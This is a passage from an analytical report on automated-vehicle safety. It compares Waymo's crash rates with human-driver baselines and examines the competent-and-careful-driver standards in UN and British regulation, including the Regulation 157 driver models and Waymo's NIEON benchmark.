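| Scanlon and colleagues | 127 million | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Police-reportable | 68% | 60–75% |
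| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

(The intervals for Waymo's latest figures follow from its crash counts if we treat the human rate as exact.)

The agreement on injury crashes is encouraging because the IIHS researchers judged the crashes themselves and used a different human benchmark. However, the studies are not fully independent, since they cover overlapping miles by the same fleet and all rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

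Earlier results were similar. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

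One criticism is that a human-driven car always has someone in it to injure, while 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison were empty. Jang compared driverless crashes from every American operator that reports them with a national sample of police records. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of that gap.

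This matters for injuries but much less for crashes. Waymo points out that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues say, unless driverless taxis add a lot of traffic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a fleet would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before total injury crashes rose.

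Some of the difference could also come from Waymo's cars being newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

The limits on where the results apply are more serious. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. There is also no reason to expect other systems to do as well. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about three times per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Most companies publish little or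 no mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate where their crash rates fall between these extremes.

### Why most drivers can be better than average

Even a perfectly measured average may describe very few drivers. Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles. Ninety have 1 crash each and ten have 9 each. The total is 180 crashes, so the average is 1.8 per million miles. An ADS with a rate of 1.5 beats the average but is worse than 90 of the 100 drivers.

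Whether that ADS makes the roads safer depends on who uses it. If all 100 people switch, crashes fall from 180 to 150. If only the ten worst drivers switch, crashes fall to 105. But if only the 90 good drivers switch, crashes rise to 225. Someone who reads that the ADS is "safer than the average driver" might reasonably conclude that switching would make them safer, but that is false for the 90 good drivers.

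Differences in mileage skew the average further, because crash rates divide all crashes by all miles and so give more weight to people who drive more. If the ten worst drivers each drove two million miles and crashed at the same rate per mile, the average would rise to about 2.5, even though nobody had become a worse driver.

Drivers differ a great deal. The 100-Car Study, an early naturalistic driving study, followed drivers for about a year. Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Real-World Behaviors of Drivers With High versus Low Rates of Crashes*, used its data to compare safe and unsafe drivers. The unsafe group averaged 1,438 crashes and near-crashes per million miles, more than seven times the safe group's 195. Seven percent of drivers had no crashes, near-crashes or lesser incidents, while the worst 7% had at least three crashes each.

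Some of this spread is luck. If 100 identical drivers averaged one crash a year, about eight of them would still have three or more. Sorting people by how many events they had, and then comparing the groups on the same events, is bound to exaggerate the difference. (The study also counted any physical contact as a crash, as well as hitting a kerb at speed, so these were mostly not crashes that police would record.)

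But the unsafe drivers also braked hard, turned sharply and swerved significantly more often in ordinary driving, which luck cannot explain. They were younger too, averaging 27 years old compared with 39. So there are real differences between drivers, even if the seven-to-one ratio overstates them.

How much this matters depends on how far the ADS beats the average. In the example of 100 people, the typical driver's rate is 56% of the average. An ADS with 35% fewer crashes than average, which is what Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo in San Francisco, would have a rate of 1.17, slightly worse than the typical driver's. An ADS with 82% fewer crashes would have a rate of 0.32 and be safer than everyone in the group. Waymo's overall injury record would be worse than the typical driver's only if the typical driver's rate were less than a fifth of the average, which would require a far more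 uneven population than the one in the example.

### Leaving out impaired and distracted drivers

Streetsblog NYC (2026) called being safer than humans "better than nothing" in its coverage of the IIHS results. The complaint is that the average includes people who should not be driving as they do, so beating it is no great achievement. A natural response is to exclude drunk, drugged and distracted drivers from the human figures.

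Doing so means removing their miles as well as their crashes. If the excluded drivers account for a share c of crashes and a share m of miles, the rate for everyone else is:

new rate = old rate × (1 − c) / (1 − m)

If impaired drivers had 30% of injury crashes but drove only 2% of the miles, excluding them from the baseline would lower the human crash rate to 71% of its original value and reduce Waymo's advantage from 82% to 75%. To remove the advantage, the excluded drivers would have to account for more than four-fifths of all injury crashes.

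Finding m is difficult. Police often record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drive without crashing. Waymo gives this as its reason for not publishing a crash rate for unimpaired, attentive drivers.

Distraction is even harder to exclude, because the same driver may be attentive for ten minutes and then look at a phone for five seconds. Suppose drivers are distracted for 20% of their miles and in 40% of their crashes. Excluding both those miles and those crashes gives a crash rate for attentive driving that is 75% of the overall rate. Excluding only the crashes gives 60%, which makes attentive drivers look safer than they are.

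Waymo says it includes these drivers in its baseline because it wants to measure its effect on the status quo. Leaving out drunk drivers would be a mistake for that purpose, since a taxi that takes a drunk person home prevents the kind of crash that the stricter baseline leaves out. But the fact that some people drive drunk does not excuse bad driving by an ADS. Teoh and colleagues think it is legitimate to compare an ADS either with how people do drive or with how well they could drive, and say that beating the average does not by itself make an ADS "safe".

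Another option is to compare driverless taxis with the drivers they most directly replace. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early automated fleets in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, including Uber's. It found that automated cars with a human safety driver on board crashed about as often as the ride-hail drivers. These data are now old, and Waymo says no public source gives ride-hail crash rates across the range of outcomes the company measures.

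### What a fleet's crash rate leaves out

A crash rate combines two quantities:

crashes per mile = conflicts per mile × share of conflicts that end in a crash

An ADS could reduce crashes by 82% by getting into 82% fewer conflicts than human drivers and handling each one no better than they do. It could also get into just as many conflicts but be 82% less likely to crash in each, or it could improve on both, since 58% fewer conflicts and a 58% lower chance of crashing in each would give almost the same total. The crash rate is about the same in all three cases, but a system that gets into as many conflicts as human drivers would frighten far more pedestrians than the other two.

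Waymo's figures show 2 single-vehicle injury crashes where average drivers would have had 72, and 15 collisions with other vehicles at intersections where they would have had 404. Single-vehicle crashes usually happen because the driver was driving too fast, drunk or half asleep, so the first reduction probably comes mostly from avoiding conflicts. The intersection reduction is harder to interpret, because the ADS may wait longer before turning or brake sooner when someone else runs a red light.

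Rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, and they now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. That makes sense if other people cause most of them. In the IIHS comparison, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. The 40% difference could be due to chance.

Jang looked for a similar pattern across all operators. In human rear-end crashes between two vehicles, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one. In driverless rear-end crashes, the ADS struck another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck it. Jang found no sign that the ADS caused others to hit it by braking abruptly, since the automated cars were already stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars.

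In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated car was stationary in 65% of cases and the human-driven car in only 6%. The automated car may have stopped in response to the danger, or it may already have been standing still when another vehicle scraped past. The records include the car's movement at impact but not whether it had responded to a conflict, so researchers cannot use them to separate collision avoidance from conflict avoidance. To judge how well an automated car handles an emergency, they have to reconstruct the event and compare it with a model of a human driver.

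Fleet rates are no more useful for judging a particular crash. Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where average drivers would have had 93. That is a 93% reduction whether or not an attentive driver could have avoided those seven. After the school crash in Santa Monica, federal investigators opened a case to find out what had happened.

### How safe people want automated cars to be

Many people want an automated driving system (ADS) to be much safer than the average driver before they will use one. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan examined why in three studies published in 2021. They attributed the demand partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who believes this has little reason to want a car that only matches the average. They also found these attitudes hard to change.

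Most drivers can be better than average, as 90 of the 100 people in the example are. But only half can be right in thinking they are better than the middle driver. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson found that 88% of an American sample placed themselves in the safer half. Many of them must have been wrong, but plenty of those could still have been safer than the mean.

A survey in China published in 2019 by Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu found that people wanted automated cars to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars more than five times as safe by that measure. But the survey was about the risk of death, for which Waymo has no separate result.

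People also react to individual crashes. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. In one, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. In the other, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A company could therefore meet the public's demand on average and still lose its support after a single crash.

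### Whether waiting costs lives

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that if people insist on nearly perfect automated cars, human drivers will go on killing people in the meantime. They modelled releasing the cars when they were 10% safer than the average driver and waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Earlier release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Waymo cites RAND's work to explain why it does not wait until its technology is perfect.

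About 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. By a rough calculation, if automated cars drove a tenth of all miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 370 deaths a year. If they were 90% safer, they would prevent about 3,300. If it takes ten years to get from 10% to 90%, starting now instead of waiting would save about 3,700 people over those ten years.

The argument assumes that an early start does not delay the better system. A few terrible crashes could lead to a ban or scare off investors, and the history of Uber and Cruise makes that a reasonable concern. In this example, each year of delay would mean about 2,900 more deaths, the annual difference between the two systems, so a delay of about 15 months would cancel the benefit of starting early. But real traffic may be the best place for an ADS to learn, in which case starting early would bring the better system sooner.

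The effect on deaths also depends on which drivers switch to self-driving cars. A car that is 10% safer than the average driver saves lives if it replaces bad drivers, but it could increase deaths if it replaces careful ones. Even if total deaths fall, some of the people killed would have survived if humans had still been driving. Their families could fairly object that fewer deaths nationally do not justify selling a car that drives worse than most people.

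In practice, nobody could know in advance that a system was 10% safer. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was 10% below the human rate, a fleet would have to drive some 35 billion miles, over which about 350 deaths would occur at current rates. A regulator who agreed with Kalra and Groves would still have to approve the system on other evidence, such as its record in less serious crashes and its performance in simulated emergencies.

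## The competent and careful driver in regulation

Regulators cannot wait for a new automated driving system (ADS) to build up a crash record, so most of their recent rules compare it with a competent and careful human driver, whose conduct they can describe in advance. The phrase is easy to agree on but harder to apply when someone has to specify how soon this driver would brake for a car that cuts in.

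### From motorway traffic jams to driving in general

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways but can prompt the driver to take back control. It came into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original text also limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. The version in force since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

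Many of the original requirements were specific. At 60 km/h, for example, the system had to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. Where the specific rules on collision risks did not apply, the 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, required the system to do at least as well as a competent and careful driver could.

The current version also forbids the system to cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". This rule needs a standard for what counts as preventable, because a driver who is quick or cautious enough could prevent almost any collision. An annex offers two computer models of a competent and careful driver as guidance. If the modeled driver avoids a crash in simulation, the crash counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

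The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles, used a different comparison. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defined an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The definition did not specify how well anyone drives that vehicle. Read literally, it comes close to the average-driver baseline. (The Commission has amended the regulation since.)

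The UN's newer rules make the competent and careful driver the general standard. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft global technical regulation for automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft's central principle is that an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

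In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum approved two texts, the global technical regulation and UN Regulation 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). There are two because countries belong to different treaties. Countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. A global technical regulation is a common text that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own national rules.

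UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that Regulation 185 was expected to take effect within about a month, but governments have until the end of January 2027 to object. According to the United Nations notice, the regulation will take effect then unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object.

Manufacturers will then have to support their claims with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. They will also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring their vehicles after launch. The British consultation paper *Automated vehicles* quotes the regulation as requiring the safety of a competent and careful driver "as a general concept". This concept doesn't include a response time or braking force, so manufacturers and officials need some way to apply it.

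### Letting manufacturers choose the method

UN experts spent much of 2026 drafting guidance on the competent and careful driver. At the end of May, Britain proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines what such a driver would do and how it applies the idea, taking account of national differences. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) mentions two kinds of method. In a reference-driver approach, engineers compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a reference driver model. In a behaviour-based approach, they list what good drivers do, such as slowing in fog or leaving room for cyclists, and check whether the ADS does the same.

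A July draft went further. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, manufacturers may use either approach or combine them, and officials should not presume that one is better. The draft also calls for any data on human drivers to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately.

The guidance is not final. The UN forum would consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 could therefore be in force for a month or more before the UN settles its advice on interpreting the regulation's main standard.

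If the choice of method is left open, a manufacturer can pick the one that makes its ADS look best. Two companies could simulate the same crash, and one could call it unavoidable while the other called it a failure. But fixing one method in law would be risky too. Regulation 157 includes specific driver models, and one of them is slower than many ordinary drivers. An open standard at least lets officials reject a poor model without first amending a treaty text, though they need enough expertise to recognise one.

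### Britain's list of good behaviours

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its maker designed it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must judge this with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Besides the careful and competent standard, the Act gives that statement a second aim, which is that the vehicles' use should make Britain's roads safer overall.

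The Act is law, but the principles the government published in June 2026 are a draft for consultation. The ten draft principles include obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle, dealing with hazards proactively, adapting to the weather and behaving predictably. The details of the authorisation process will need another consultation.

The Act would have allowed a higher standard than careful and competent driving. Some people wanted one, arguing that careful and competent driving is a modest standard even for humans and that machines can do better. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. The government kept that standard mainly because nobody had defined a measurable higher one. It also expected extra requirements to delay the vehicles and any safety benefits they bring.

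To describe careful and competent driving, the British agencies responsible for driving tests and vehicle approval have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems. It defines a competent and careful driver as someone who drives well enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners, a standard that is presumably well above average.

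With this approach, an official can watch whether a car slows down for a blind bend, whereas detecting a difference in fatal crash rates would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The official can also give credit for caution before anything goes wrong.

The government then reasons, on weaker grounds, that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as those drivers. We can infer a lot about a person from a short driving test, because someone who handles junctions well can almost certainly recognise a fire engine or a child in a Halloween costume. But an ADS might pass every item on the list and still fail at something no examiner would think to check. A list of behaviours is also little help in a sudden emergency. It requires the ADS to respond in time, but someone still has to decide how much time a good driver would need.

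### A car cuts in

Regulation 157 includes two models that define the competent and careful driver in numbers. They cover situations in which another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes. The simulated drivers can brake but not steer. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) explains both models and tests them on cars cutting in.

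The regulation calls one of them performance model 1. It works with fixed limits, so "threshold model" is a handier name. Suppose a slower car in the next lane starts to move across:

1. The simulated driver ignores the other car until it is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its own lane. Up to that point, the model treats the movement as normal wandering.
2. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
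3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before the brakes come on.
4. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC) is below 2 seconds. If it is longer, the driver waits.
5. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared and stays there.

Now suppose the gap is closing at 10 metres per second and the other car keeps a steady speed. During the 1.15 seconds of delay, the gap shrinks by 11.5 metres. While the braking builds up, it shrinks by another 5.5 metres and the closing speed falls to 7.7 metres per second. Removing the rest of that speed takes 3.9 metres:

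11.5 + 5.5 + 3.9 ≈ 21 metres

The crash therefore counts as preventable only if the gap is at least about 21 metres when the other car drifts over the 0.375-metre limit. A driver who responded half a second sooner would need about 16 metres.

Imagine that the gap is 18 metres and the ADS crashes. The threshold model would also crash, with the cars still closing at about 24 km/h, so under this model the ADS is not at fault. The driver who responds half a second sooner would avoid the other car with 2 metres to spare. The ADS passes or fails depending on that half second, and the affected range grows with the closing speed:

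| Closing speed | Smallest preventable gap, threshold model | With a response 0.5 s faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 9 m | 6 m |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 21 m | 16 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 36 m | 29 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 55 m | 45 m |

The driver in this model brakes nearly twice as hard as the average that crash recorders measured in cars running off the road. But its response time is fixed at 1.15 seconds, although real drivers respond sooner when the danger is obvious. The regulation doesn't give a source for its figures, though Olleja and colleagues cite a document from Japan's car manufacturers' association for some of the background.

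The fixed limits also make the simulated driver brake late when the other car moves across quickly. For example, lanes might be 3.5 metres wide and cars 1.8 metres wide, with each car starting in the middle of its lane. If the other car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the simulated driver can brake about 1.5 seconds before it enters their path. At 1.5 metres per second, the driver starts braking about 0.3 seconds after the car is already in the way. A human would probably see the faster movement as more urgent, but the threshold model uses only the car's position.

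The simulated driver waits for the TTC to fall below 2 seconds before reacting. At closing speeds above about 26 metres per second (94 km/h), that leaves too little time to brake, so the driver crashes however early the other car came into view. This is an odd limitation for a driver who is supposed to be careful, but it would rarely matter for cars cutting in, because a car at 130 km/h would have to meet one doing less than 36 km/h.

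### Braking in proportion to the danger

The regulation's other model, performance model 2, uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true). This lets the model begin by braking lightly, whereas the threshold model does nothing at a TTC of 2.1 seconds and brakes hard at 1.9.

It first checks whether the other car's sideways movement could bring it into the driver's path, and then whether the two cars' speeds would make that dangerous. If so, it calculates a proactive score, which measures how far the situation is from careful, defensive driving, and a critical score, which measures whether a crash is imminent.

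While the critical score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the proactive score, up to a comfortable limit of 4 metres per second squared. A proactive score of 0.25 would produce braking of 1 metre per second squared, which passengers would barely notice. Once the critical score rises above zero, braking can reach 6 metres per second squared.

That is weaker than the threshold model's 7.6, but at a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the weaker braking needs only about 1.2 metres more distance. Starting to brake an eighth of a second sooner would make up for it, and the fuzzy model often starts much sooner than that.

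*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a 2022 paper from the European Commission's research centre, set out the fuzzy approach. The researchers tested it on drone footage of ordinary motorway traffic, where it often braked for cars that never left their lane. Ordinary traffic can reveal such false alarms, but it includes few emergencies that would test whether a model brakes in time.

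### Thirty-eight near-crashes replayed

Olleja and colleagues ran that test on 38 SHRP2 near-crashes in which a slower car had cut in. They reconstructed both vehicles' movements from the video, removed the human driver's braking, and kept the car at a constant speed until the model being tested triggered braking. This is a counterfactual simulation, a replay of a recorded event with a different driver.

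With nobody braking at all, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The results with a driver were:

| | Human drivers | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Other car still fully in its own lane when braking began | 63% | 35% | 71% |

(The threshold model never braked in four events, none of which ended in a crash. Its timing and lane figures cover the other 34.)

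The threshold model braked later than the human in 27 of those 34 events. In all three of its crashes, the other car had moved sideways relatively fast, a weakness one would expect from the model's fixed limits. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the model does not behave like a competent and careful driver.

They think the fuzzy model may be too careful. It braked more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. This could make the test unfair to an ADS. For example, a car might wobble slightly in its lane and, two seconds later, dart across. The fuzzy model might avoid a crash only because it had already braked for the wobble, which a careful human would have ignored. If an ADS crashed in the same situation, the regulation would treat the crash as preventable even though no human would have prevented it.

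The comparison favours the humans in one respect, because the researchers chose only near-crashes, which every human driver had by definition avoided turning into crashes. This probably didn't matter much, because only 3 of the 685 cut-in events in their original search were crashes, although many of the 685 were not very dangerous. The researchers also left out events in which distraction had contributed. That is reasonable when the standard is a careful driver, but it means the humans were not a cross-section of all drivers.

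Other features of the sample probably made the human drivers look worse than careful drivers. Two-thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers. SHRP2's near-crashes also leave out most drivers who saw the other car early and slowed gently. Olleja and colleagues believe the sample was about average or slightly below. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should usually have braked before these drivers did, and the threshold model's half-second delay is more serious than it appears.

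That half second may be slightly too large. The study counted a human response from the moment the car was slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared, which can happen when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator, before touching the brake. The three crashes do not depend on this detail, but they came from only 24 dangerous events, so the model's true crash rate in such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 32%.

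The study also covers only part of what the regulation requires of the models. It left out drivers who steered to safety, and it did not test the models on situations where the car ahead brakes, or changes lane and reveals a slower car. In the simulations, the car cutting in always followed its original path, although a real driver might have noticed the other car and moved back. So the evidence is good enough to doubt the threshold model for fast cut-ins, but it doesn't show how either model performs in general.

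### What "careful" adds to "competent"

A skilled driver who reads messages at 100 km/h is competent but not careful. The British government makes the same distinction when it explains why its standard is higher than the average driver's. A careful driver pays attention, stays sober, obeys the rules, chooses a speed that suits the conditions and expects other people to make mistakes.

Much of this care has already had its effect by the time another car is cutting in. The threshold model includes very little of it. Its driver never looks away, but does nothing about a developing risk until the limits are crossed. The fuzzy model is meant to include more of this care through its proactive score, while its critical score represents the skill to brake when a crash is close. The text of Regulation 157 also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards pedestrians and vehicles cutting in, so an ADS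 that only reacted well would not fully comply.

British law has long treated this driver as a standard that people ought to meet, whether or not they do. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. Beginners get no allowance: in *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner who had hit a lamp post to the standard of an experienced driver.

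But the standard is within human ability. Most people drive competently and carefully for long stretches, and some do so on nearly every trip. Nobody does so at every moment for a lifetime, so the standard describes good driving realistically but is an idealised picture of any particular driver.

This leaves open how quickly the driver in the model should respond, since even sober, attentive people who follow the rules differ in response time. If the model uses their median response time, half of them fail the standard. If it uses the response time of the slowest person we would still call careful, nearly all of them pass, and so does a fairly slow ADS. The criminal law suggests the second reading, because it marks the point at which driving becomes blameworthy. The British draft also describes its standard as the minimum.

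It is hard to see the threshold model as even the minimum for a careful driver, because about four-fifths of a fairly ordinary group of drivers brake sooner and avoid three crashes that the model does not. A minimum is supposed to be lower than what most good drivers achieve, so one could argue that braking later than most people is not a fault in itself. That defence is weak because the drivers in the comparison were not selected for being good.

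Makers who choose a reference-driver approach under Regulation 185 will have to say where their reference driver falls in this range. *Automated vehicles* mentions one operator that compares its ADS with an "ideal human driver" who is never tired or distracted, and suggests that this may resemble a careful and competent driver under some definitions. An ADS that matched such a driver in emergencies would easily meet a minimum standard for responding to them, but it could still take less care beforehand than good drivers do.

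## Expert and always-attentive drivers as the baseline

Some people would rather compare an automated driving system (ADS) with an expert driver, because a minimum standard can seem too low for a machine that never gets tired. "Expert" can mean someone who reacts quickly, controls a car at the limits of its grip, or recognises hazards early. A driver can be very good at one of these skills and poor at the others, and the skills are not equally useful for avoiding crashes.

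### What expert drivers are good at

In laboratory tests, people react fastest in their late teens and twenties. Yet American teenagers have nearly three times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers aged 20 and over, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

Differences in reaction speed seem to shrink on the road. In 1986, Paul Olson and Michael Sivak had people drive over the top of a hill, where they unexpectedly found a piece of foam rubber in their lane. Young and older drivers took about equally long to respond, and 95% of each group did so within about 1.6 seconds. Even a driver who does react sooner can easily lose that advantage by driving slightly faster. At 50 km/h, reacting a tenth of a second sooner shortens the stopping distance by 1.4 metres, but driving at 55 km/h instead adds more than 4 metres, assuming a one-second response and hard braking.

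Young drivers are also worse at anticipating hazards. In 2005, Anuj Pradhan and colleagues tracked drivers' eyes in simulated situations such as passing a parked truck that could hide a pedestrian. Drivers aged 16 and 17 looked for the hidden danger about a third of the time, compared with about two-thirds for drivers aged 60 to 75.

Skill at handling a car can even make a driver less safe. Allan Williams and Brian O'Neill found in 1974 that licensed racing drivers had more crashes and speeding tickets on public roads than ordinary drivers of the same age and sex. People who take up racing probably already like speed, though, so their skill may not be the cause. In a more informative experiment in 1996, Nils Petter Gregersen trained some Swedish learners to brake and swerve on a slippery track, and taught others mainly how easily such manoeuvres go wrong. Both groups later performed about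 equally well, but the learners trained in the manoeuvres expected to do better. In Norway, Alf Glad found that young men crashed more often after a compulsory course in driving on slippery roads, as one would expect if the course made them overconfident.

Experience helps in some emergencies. In 2013, Gustav Markkula and colleagues used a simulator to test how truck drivers responded to a sudden rear-end conflict on a slippery road. Novices crashed more often than experienced drivers, mainly because they took longer to start steering. Markkula and colleagues suggest that the novices may not have expected to need to steer. If so, the experienced drivers steered sooner because they knew they might have to, not because they had faster reflexes.

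The evidence is best for early recognition of hazards. Frank McKenna and J. L. Crick found that police drivers with advanced training spotted hazards on video sooner than other experienced drivers. A large study for the British transport department linked the country's hazard perception test to about 11% fewer crashes of certain kinds in new drivers' first year. Driver training in general has a much poorer record. A Cochrane review of 24 trials found no good evidence that courses for licensed drivers prevent crashes.

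A company that promises to match an expert driver should say which of the expert's abilities it means. Recognizing hazards early helps mostly before a conflict starts, so a test that begins with the conflict measures little of this ability.

### How Waymo models a driver who never looks away

NIEON, Waymo's model of a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict, is closer to an ordinary driver on a good day than to a racing driver. Waymo (2022) uses it to evaluate new software releases for its driverless cars. For a car that cuts in from the next lane, the method works like this:

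1. Analysts write down what a driver would normally expect (the other car will stay in its lane) and the surprising alternative (it will cut in).
2. They mark the moment when the other car starts to move sideways, which is the first surprising evidence. They make another mark when it starts to cross the lane line, since by then the driver can hardly doubt what is happening.
3. A formula fitted to recordings of attentive drivers turns the time between the marks into a response time.
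4. Three versions of the simulated driver then respond. One brakes in its lane, one brakes and swerves left, and one brakes and swerves right.
5. The version with the best outcome becomes the benchmark.

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the other car drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second from the middle of its lane. It reaches the line after 1.7 seconds. The formula for rear-end conflicts is 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 times the time between the marks, here 1.7 seconds, so NIEON would start braking 1.4 seconds after the drift began. The threshold model in UN Regulation 157 would start at 1.9 seconds. If the car drifted at 1.5 metres per second, NIEON would start braking at 0.9 seconds and the threshold model at 1.4 seconds. Waymo has fitted response times for other types of conflict separately, so its own figures for a cut-in will differ somewhat. NIEON's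 lead of about half a second is similar to real drivers' lead over the threshold model in replayed near-crashes.

The rear-end formula comes from 36 events. Waymo's researchers examined 60 and left out 14 in which the driver looked away and one in which the driver was sleepy, as the definition of NIEON requires. They dropped four more for technical reasons and five because the driver never responded. Excluding those five is harder to defend, because if any of them were watching the road and froze, they were attentive too, and the NIEON model assumes that an attentive driver always responds.

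NIEON's response time is a single estimate for attentive people in a given situation, so many of them would respond sooner. But NIEON controls the car better than most drivers. Scanlon and colleagues model it as reaching a deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in less than 0.3 seconds. They derived these values from human crashes and near-crashes, but recorders in cars that ran off the road showed drivers braking at only about 4. At 40 km/h, full braking at 8.3 stops a car in 7.4 metres, while braking at 4 takes 15.4 metres. NIEON could therefore respond about 0.7 seconds later than a driver braking at 4 and still stop in the same distance.

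NIEON also gets credit for the best of the three manoeuvres, as Kusano and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a driver must pick one before knowing how it will turn out. Scanlon and colleagues limit this advantage by ruling out swerves that leave the road or hit a kerb, and swerves towards the side a crossing vehicle is coming from if that vehicle could brake and stop in the way.

NIEON itself cannot recognise hazards early. It takes over the car when the conflict begins, at whatever speed and position the ADS had chosen.

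### The same fatal crashes with a different driver

Scanlon and colleagues started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They obtained records for 92, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing what the work was for. They then excluded crashes involving heavy vehicles, faster roads or places the ADS could not drive, which left 72. In these crashes, the drivers of 39 cars had to respond to someone else's surprising move.

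The researchers put the simulated ADS in each of those 39 cars and let it approach in its usual way. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three cases, which neither careful driving nor quick reactions could have prevented. In 20 cases, it avoided the collision without any urgent braking or steering. The other 16 became conflicts, and the researchers ran those again with NIEON taking over from the ADS:

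| | Waymo's ADS | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented, out of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on conflicts avoided, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection conflicts avoided, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The last row compares the simulations with the original crashes by the risk of serious injury, estimated from the speed and direction of each impact. The ADS left 7% of the original risk and NIEON left 16%.

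The difference in collisions is only two crashes. If the ADS and NIEON were equally good, both crashes would favour the ADS by luck a quarter of the time. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because the ADS had the lower risk in all six conflicts where at least one of them crashed. However, all six involved someone turning left across the car's path, and the ADS did better mainly because it responded sooner. In three of them, NIEON had not started to brake or steer when the vehicles hit. If the response times Waymo gave NIEON for left turns are too slow, the same mistake would affect all six results. This is difficult to check from the paper, which Scanlon and colleagues say is not a comprehensive technical summary of the model.

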